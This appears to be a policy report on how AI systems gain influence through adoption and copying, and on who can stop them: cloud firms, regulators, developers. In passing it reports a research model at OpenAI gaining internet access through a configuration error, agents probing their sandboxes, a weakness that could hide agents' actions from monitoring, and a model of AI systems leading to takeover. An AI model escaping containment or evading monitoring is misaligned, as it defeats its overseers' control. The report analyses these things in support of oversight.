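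Words and punctuation that chatbots use often are another trace. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the use of "delve", "interplay" and "testament" has more than doubled, and em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. People used all of these before chatbots existed, so none of them is enough to identify a particular text as AI-written.

People may also be picking up these words themselves, which is the more interesting possibility for influence. Webpages can't show whether this is happening, because a page with "delve" in it may come straight from a chatbot. Unscripted speech would be better evidence, since nobody can paste text into a conversation. But even if the word became more common in speech, people might have learned it from a chatbot, from articles that a chatbot wrote, or from colleagues who had started using it. Someone who has adopted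 a chatbot's vocabulary also hasn't necessarily adopted any of its opinions.

People are bad at recognizing AI images. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* (Emberson and Das, Epoch, 2026) found that American adults recognize images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) also found 54% accuracy, among 165 people who looked at deliberately difficult cases and hardly improved with practice. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, a larger Microsoft experiment by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, measured 62% accuracy over about 287,000 judgments. The three studies used images of different difficulty, so the best evidence that the task is getting harder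 is the drop from 71% to 54% within Emberson and Das's data.

An accuracy of 54% is worth very little in practice. Suppose one image in ten on a website comes from an AI, and a visitor is right 54% of the time about both real and generated images. When the visitor calls an image AI-generated, the chance that it is one is

0.1 × 0.54 / (0.1 × 0.54 + 0.9 × 0.46) ≈ 12%

compared with 10% for an image picked at random. At 71% accuracy it would be 21%. Asking many people would help if they made different mistakes, but a convincing fake tends to fool most of them at once.

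### Why good advice, marketing and an AI's own influence look alike

Suppose a chatbot recommends a pension fund and 50,000 of its users move their savings there. The fund may be the best choice for them, its owners may have paid the chatbot's developer, or the model may favor it for reasons that neither the developer nor the users chose. In all three cases, outsiders see the same recommendation and the same 50,000 new customers.

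A rule from probability theory makes this precise. An observer who compares two explanations should update as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the trace if the AI pursues its own ends) / (chance of the trace if it doesn't)

If 50,000 new customers are equally likely under either explanation, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer has learned nothing. Someone who put the odds of the sinister explanation at 1 to 100 should keep them there, however many customers arrive.

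Detecting AI text doesn't help much here either. A webpage praising the fund may clearly look AI-written because the fund's marketing department used a chatbot, or because a satisfied customer wanted help with the grammar. Readers have argued over who is influencing whom even in the posts by users of spiral personas, which are public and often obviously AI-written.

Observers can tell the explanations apart only in cases where their predictions differ. Anyone can do some of this from outside by asking the chatbot the same question on behalf of many imaginary customers. Honest advice should change when the fund is a bad choice for the customer. If the recommendation stays the same, something else is behind it, but observers can't tell from the answers whether that is a payment, a careless instruction from the developer or a tendency the model picked up in training. For that, they need the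 developer's instructions, its contracts and details of the training. The test also misses a bias that appears only after weeks of conversation with one person.

Social networks and AI companies sometimes publish reports on covert campaigns, in which people use a model to write posts for large numbers of fake accounts. These reports usually identify who is responsible better than an outsider could, because the company can examine the accounts and, if the campaign used its own model, the prompts. The prompts can show that a customer ordered the posts, which makes the influence the customer's and not the model's. But the number of fake accounts is weak evidence of how many readers changed their minds. Measuring that requires a control group, as in the persuasion experiments, and real campaigns don't have one.

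### Which channel is easier to detect

Adoption is easier to detect than copying but harder to interpret. Without asking the developer, a survey firm can find out in a few weeks how many people use a chatbot. An agent's log is usually on a private server and may go unread for months, but the right person can learn from it what the agent did, when, and often for whom. The attack on Hugging Face was traced in nine days, while it is still unclear, after years of published user numbers, why ChatGPT grew quickly in some months and slowly in others.

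Outsiders can see copying in the aggregate through chip sales, though not individual agents. Growth in the number of users is easy to detect, but harmful influence within that growth is probably harder to detect than a break-in. Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it, but a person whom a chatbot has slowly talked into a worse decision may never notice, and so has nothing to report.

The delays measured here are also probably shorter than the true ones, because we know only about incidents that someone has already attributed, which favors those attributed quickly. Suppose 100 incidents all happened 180 days ago, and the time needed to attribute them is spread evenly between 0 and 400 days. By now we would know of 45, with an average delay of 90 days, although the true average is 200. Incidents that nobody will ever attribute don't enter the average.

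OpenAI was also the operator in both of the measured cases. It searched its records and told the victims, though slowly. A company that has reported no incidents may have had none or may not have looked for them.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and check how many of the next catch have marks. AI companies and victims could do the same with incidents. If companies found 40 in a year, victims independently found 20, and 10 were on both lists, the estimated total would be

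40 × 20 / 10 = 80

The two lists together contain 50 incidents, so about 30 would remain undetected. The true number would probably be higher, because large attacks are more likely to appear on both lists, which inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate. OpenAI found both of the incidents above and the victim found one independently, but two incidents are far too few for an estimate.

The method wouldn't work yet for an AI that gains influence of its own through adoption, because there is no confirmed case to put on either list.

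## Where people can intervene

Copying depends on a few organizations that can each stop a lot of it at once. A cloud company, for example, can close a customer's account on the day it decides to, which stops every copy running there. Adoption depends on millions of people who can mostly refuse only for themselves, and nobody can make a billion people stop trusting a chatbot in a day.

### Who can stop copies

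| Who decides | What they can stop | Time from decision to effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model, whose weights only the company holds | All instances on chips it controls | Hours to days | Delayed research, lost revenue |
| Cloud company | All instances in a customer's account | Hours to days | Lost rent, legal claims |
| Government | Sales and large rentals of chips, through licenses | Months | Lost exports, court cases |
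| Owner of a website or network | Agents' access to its own systems | Hours | Lost service for human visitors |

The times are rough estimates. For example, Services Australia took its Medicare statistics site offline the evening of the day it confirmed the flaw.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent their chips from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). For most copies of ChatGPT or Claude, either the developer or the cloud company that hosts the copy can therefore stop it without the other's consent.

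One compute provider usually can't shut down a whole model, though. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. If one of the four cut it off, Anthropic could serve its customers from the other three, with less compute. Providers also have little reason to cut off a customer, since they would lose the revenue, which for xAI is up to $15 billion a year.

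Five decisions could also stop less AI than the figure of 71% suggests, because much of that compute does other work, such as choosing what people see in their Instagram feed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. If all five had switched everything off, more than half of the world's compute could have kept running.

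That share will probably grow. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadrupled every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. The two companies' decisions would then apply to most of the world's AI copies.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. On 20 September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training and "internal inference" on 1 October, so customers' agents seem to have kept running during the pause.

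During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. The September incident happened about a month after OpenAI announced this partial pause. A pause gives a company time for repairs but doesn't guarantee that the repairs are good enough.

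Outsiders can't easily check the fixes either. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no amount. The effect of a pause on growth is easier to estimate. If the number of instances grows 3.4-fold a year and growth stops for 11 days, the number on any later date will be slightly less than 4% lower than it would have been. A company could accept that loss several times a year, but such a short pause barely changes how much influence copies have in the long run, so it helps only if the company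 uses the time to fix something.

OpenAI decided on its own when to stop and when to start again. A government would need far more control to be able to halt the whole industry. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, points out that creating this ability means concentrating a huge amount of power in a regulator, and that controls on AI can be very costly and meet fierce opposition.

The regulator would also have to know when to use that power. EleutherAI built a mathematical model of AI systems that help to build their successors, some of them uncooperatively, in ways that make later systems harder to oversee. Under its central assumptions, the uncooperative share of that work settles at about 25%, but modest changes to the assumptions lead to either safety or takeover. Observed misbehavior is only a partial guide, because every safe path in the model has a dangerous one that looks almost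 the same from outside. EleutherAI says its model is less rigorous than academic work, so the 25% figure is weak evidence. The difficulty of reading warning signs extends beyond this model, and it makes an early halt hard to justify to those who would lose from it.

### Copies that nobody can recall

These measures work only for models whose weights stay with the developer. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't recall them or stop anyone with a few dozen suitable chips from running the model. It can still withhold the weights of later models.

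Open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, or six to seven months in hacking skills, so a developer's power to withhold an ability is temporary. If a company withdraws a closed model because it is too good at some dangerous task, and the gap holds, an open model of similar ability will appear a few months later. An eleven-day pause would end well before then, but a permanent ban by one company doesn't achieve much once the open model is available.

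Cloud companies can still close the accounts of people who misuse open models, so most copies of these models have one strong point of control instead of two. Copies on privately owned chips have no strong point of control. The chips' owners and their electricity suppliers would have to act one at a time, which makes stopping a widespread open model similar to slowing adoption.

Open weights have advantages too. Small companies can use the models without paying the developer, and researchers can examine them. Because an open model can't be recalled, its users can't lose it through one company's decision.

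### Rules on who may rent chips

Requiring cloud companies to identify their customers would make it easier to find out who is running an agent. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), American cloud companies would have needed customer identification programs like those of banks, and would have had to report when foreigners used their services to train large AI models. The department could also have restricted customers involved in malicious hacking. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the rule as not enacted.

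The United States has since adopted a narrower rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) wants to keep companies that can't legally buy advanced American chips from using them through data centers in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will use its chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

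"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is around 760 H100s, or four NVL72 racks. That is enough to run roughly 2,000 to 6,000 long-running agents on a model like Kimi K2.6. Data centers that already provide more than this to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license.

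The rule requires suppliers to ask foreign data centers whether any of their customers fall into the restricted group, and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). These checks depend on where a customer comes from and don't cover what it runs, so a company from Ohio or France can rent a hundred times the threshold without triggering them. The 2024 proposal would have been more useful for tracing an agent to its operator.

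Courts may also limit the new rule. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legal authority. A cloud company that sues can cite both the earlier advice and the support for the bill against the bureau.

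The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its export category for model weights. This changes little in practice, because the government had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. But the United States now controls the renting of chips while no longer having a control written specifically for model weights.

### Adoption has more gatekeepers

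| Who decides | What they can refuse | Time from decision to effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Their own use | Minutes | Lost convenience |
| Employer or public agency | Use at work | Weeks to months | Retraining, lost output |
| Editor or software maintainer | Changes to one publication or program | Minutes to days | Time spent checking |
| Regulator or legislature | Products in its territory | Months to years | Court cases, lost products |
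| Developer | One model or feature, for all its users | A day | Protests, lost subscribers |

An employer can ban a chatbot on office computers, but staff may keep using it on their phones. A country can ban it while its neighbors promote it. The developer can withdraw it from everyone at once, but that doesn't remove the opinions people formed while using it or their habit of asking an AI.

A single refusal can protect many people. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in August 2026, AI agents pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and he rejected it. Maintainers decide which changes go into a program, so when one rejects a bad change, everyone who installs the program benefits, most without knowing it.

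The weakness is that every maintainer has to refuse. If each of them turns down bad code 95% of the time, and agents approach 50 projects, the chance that all 50 refuse is

0.95^50 ≈ 8%

Maintainers warn one another, so when one notices an attempt, the next is more likely to refuse. The calculation leaves this out because it assumes that they decide independently. A shared warning probably takes less effort than training every maintainer to be right 99% of the time, which would raise the chance to only about 61%.

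To stop the spread of advocacy, by contrast, people don't all have to refuse. Suppose each advocate for an AI system would produce R new ones, but a share z of the people who would otherwise be won over now refuse. Each advocate then produces R(1 − z), and the spread dies out when

z > 1 − 1/R

If each person who adopts an AI system leads R others to adopt it on average, growth stops when a fraction 1 − 1/R of those others refuse. That is about 17% if R is 1.2 and half if R is 2. Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how many people to vaccinate. Nobody knows R for any AI system. Refusals count only if they come from people who would otherwise have adopted the system, so a warning that convinces only confirmed skeptics doesn't slow growth.

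### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The attempt to take GPT-4o away from people who were attached to it has left a more detailed public record than any other attempt of its kind. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days and lists the dates below.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Released GPT-4o |
| April 2025 | Rolled back an update that had made it too flattering |
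| 7 August 2025 | Replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from ChatGPT |
| August 2025 | Restored it after protests |
| 27 September 2025 | Confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of emotional conversations |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced that it would retire GPT-4o |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired it from ChatGPT |

The protest in August 2025 was fast and, as far as anyone can count, small. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected all English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August and found 1,482, from 381 accounts. OpenAI gave in almost at once. Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026) says the model was back in less than 24 hours, while Lai says it took days. One may be counting the time until OpenAI promised to bring the model back, and the other the time until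 it actually returned.

Lai sorted the posts by what people had lost. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, such as a creative business built around its style, and 27% described an emotional attachment. Many protesters also objected to how OpenAI had made the change. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of the others. Among the 31 posts that used words like "forced", 16 (52%) made such claims. This is weak evidence that force caused the protest, because the sample is small and people who are already angry may choose stronger words. But it is consistent with how other users have reacted to imposed updates.

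The protest in February 2026 was bigger, but OpenAI retired the model anyway. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement. In mid-February, a petition to bring the model back had 21,900 signatures. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the movement accused OpenAI, which had given 15 days' notice, of failing to give "plenty of notice" and of breaking promises about how long the model would stay.

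These numbers are small next to the number of people who used the model. The 61,846 posts came from 6,270 accounts, about ten per account. When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. If that means weekly users, it was up to 900,000 people, and fewer than one in a hundred of them posted under the hashtag. The 0.1% also understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because the restored version was only for paying customers. There were about 59 million of them in February, so 900,000 would be 1.5%.

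According to OpenAI, the smaller protest succeeded because users needed more time to move their projects and missed GPT-4o's warmth, and the larger one failed because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had since improved on both points. This is plausible, although the company had a reason to explain it this way. Six months with a different default had also reduced the number of people who would notice the loss, from nearly everyone who used the model in August to the few who had gone out of their way to keep it in February.

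The protest therefore delayed the withdrawal by 190 days. Even after the withdrawal, developers could still use a November 2024 version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API when Wu wrote in August 2026.

### Why withdrawal gets more expensive

The total effort of switching away from a withdrawn system is roughly the number of its users multiplied by the effort each needs to switch, and both grow while the system is popular. The system that starts with 10 million users has 502 million after two years. If a new user needs one hour to switch, and a user of two years needs five because they have to rebuild projects and habits, the total rises from 10 million hours to 2.5 billion. That is a 250-fold increase, while the number of users grew 50-fold.

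Advocates add to this by making the downsides visible to the company and to politicians. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how safely different GPT models respond to users in distress, mentions a researcher who warns that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, and who regards the attachment itself as a safety problem. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) considers why companies might keep such systems running longer than is technically optimal. People's opposition and a company's delay can both arise without the model wanting anything, since a company that trains for pleasant conversation would get the same result.

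In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a general version of this problem. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to change. An AI system with a doubling time of a few months could move quickly from the first stage to the second.

The GPT-4o case is some evidence against the most pessimistic view. Nearly all of its users moved to newer models within six months, and ChatGPT kept growing. People seem to rely on the product more than on any particular model, so a company with a good successor can replace a faulty model with fairly little disruption. Withdrawing ChatGPT entirely would be much harder, and no company has tried anything like it.

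The protesters also rarely left. Only 2% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives, while 28% of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o said nothing could replace it. These percentages are rough because a language model sorted the posts and could not assign 23% of them to any theme. Lai, who also found few posts about moving elsewhere, thinks many users saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model. For example, one user believed their companion, Rui, could not exist without GPT-4o.

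The users in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* often thought the opposite and took their personas to other companies' models. When a company withdraws a model, these users have a reason to move, and the persona may end up on more models than before. Lai suggests that companies should make endings easier by offering archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. This would make withdrawal less painful for users and easier for companies. But the same tools would make personas easier to move, so withdrawing a model would do less to stop a persona that harms its users.

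### Rules for companion chatbots

Governments have begun to regulate AI systems that people treat as companions. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, after a draft in December 2025. New York has had a law on companion chatbots since November 2025, and California since January 2026.

| | China (December 2025 draft) | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | Reminder after two hours of continuous use | At the start and every three hours | If they could mistake it for a person; every three hours for minors |
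| Suicide risk | A human takes over the conversation | Provider must have a procedure | Provider must have a procedure and publish it |
| Dependence | Provider must watch for it and step in | No rule | Reminders to take a break, for minors |
| Enforcement | Government regulators | State attorney general | Lawsuits by injured users |

The Chinese draft went furthest. It barred providers from designing services to replace users' social contacts and required them to give notice before taking a service offline, a rule that would have applied to the first withdrawal of GPT-4o. But a provider that must watch for dependence has to analyze its users' emotions, and a company or government could use that information for other purposes.

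The American laws rely mostly on disclosure, which probably does little to reduce attachment. The people who mourned GPT-4o knew it was software. A reminder helps someone who has been misled, but it gives no new information to someone who says, as one of Lai's users did, that the model is more than code to them. Procedures for responding to suicidal users address a more serious harm and are easier to check, because a regulator can test a chatbot's replies.

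All three governments act slowly compared with a developer. China's rules took about seven months to go from draft to taking effect, and the American proposal on cloud customers has not become law after almost three years. None of these rules is mainly about persuasion. A chatbot that gives political advice without pretending to be a friend can comply easily, however many people it persuades.

### Limits on persuasion and free speech

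A law that limited how persuasive an AI may be would go much further, and it could also limit lawful speech. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models were most persuasive when told to give people a lot of facts, so a limit on persuasiveness would mainly be a limit on information. It would also affect useful products, such as chatbots that persuade smokers to quit or patients to take their medicine. Companionship has benefits too. Wu cites interviews with 18 users of the companion app Replika, who described their relationships with it as rewarding.

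The US First Amendment also protects paid persuasion. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that required professional fundraisers to tell people, before asking for money, how much of their past collections had gone to charity.

One reply is that the First Amendment protects people, not chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The decision was preliminary, and it doesn't answer the whole objection, because companies choose what their models write and people have an interest in reading it, whether or not a person wrote it.

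A better reply is to regulate how an AI persuades and leave its opinions alone. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. A speed limit for paid political campaigns and fundraising would remove much of the AI's advantage without banning any argument. The same limit on all chatbots would ruin them for programming and research, so lawmakers would have to define a campaign narrowly. A narrow definition would not cover a chatbot that influences its users a little every day without anyone paying for that influence.

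Accuracy rules that ban false claims would reduce persuasive power only slightly, because false claims don't seem to have been what convinced people in the experiments. The rules would also require someone to decide what is false in the middle of a political dispute, and free speech law exists to limit that kind of power.

Disclosure rules have a stronger legal basis. In *Riley* the Court noted that a state may still require professional fundraisers to disclose their professional status. A law could similarly require a chatbot to reveal that a company pays for its recommendations. Users of the chatbot that recommends a pension fund would then know whether the fund had paid for the recommendation. They still wouldn't know whether the model itself is biased, because a developer can't disclose a bias that it hasn't found.
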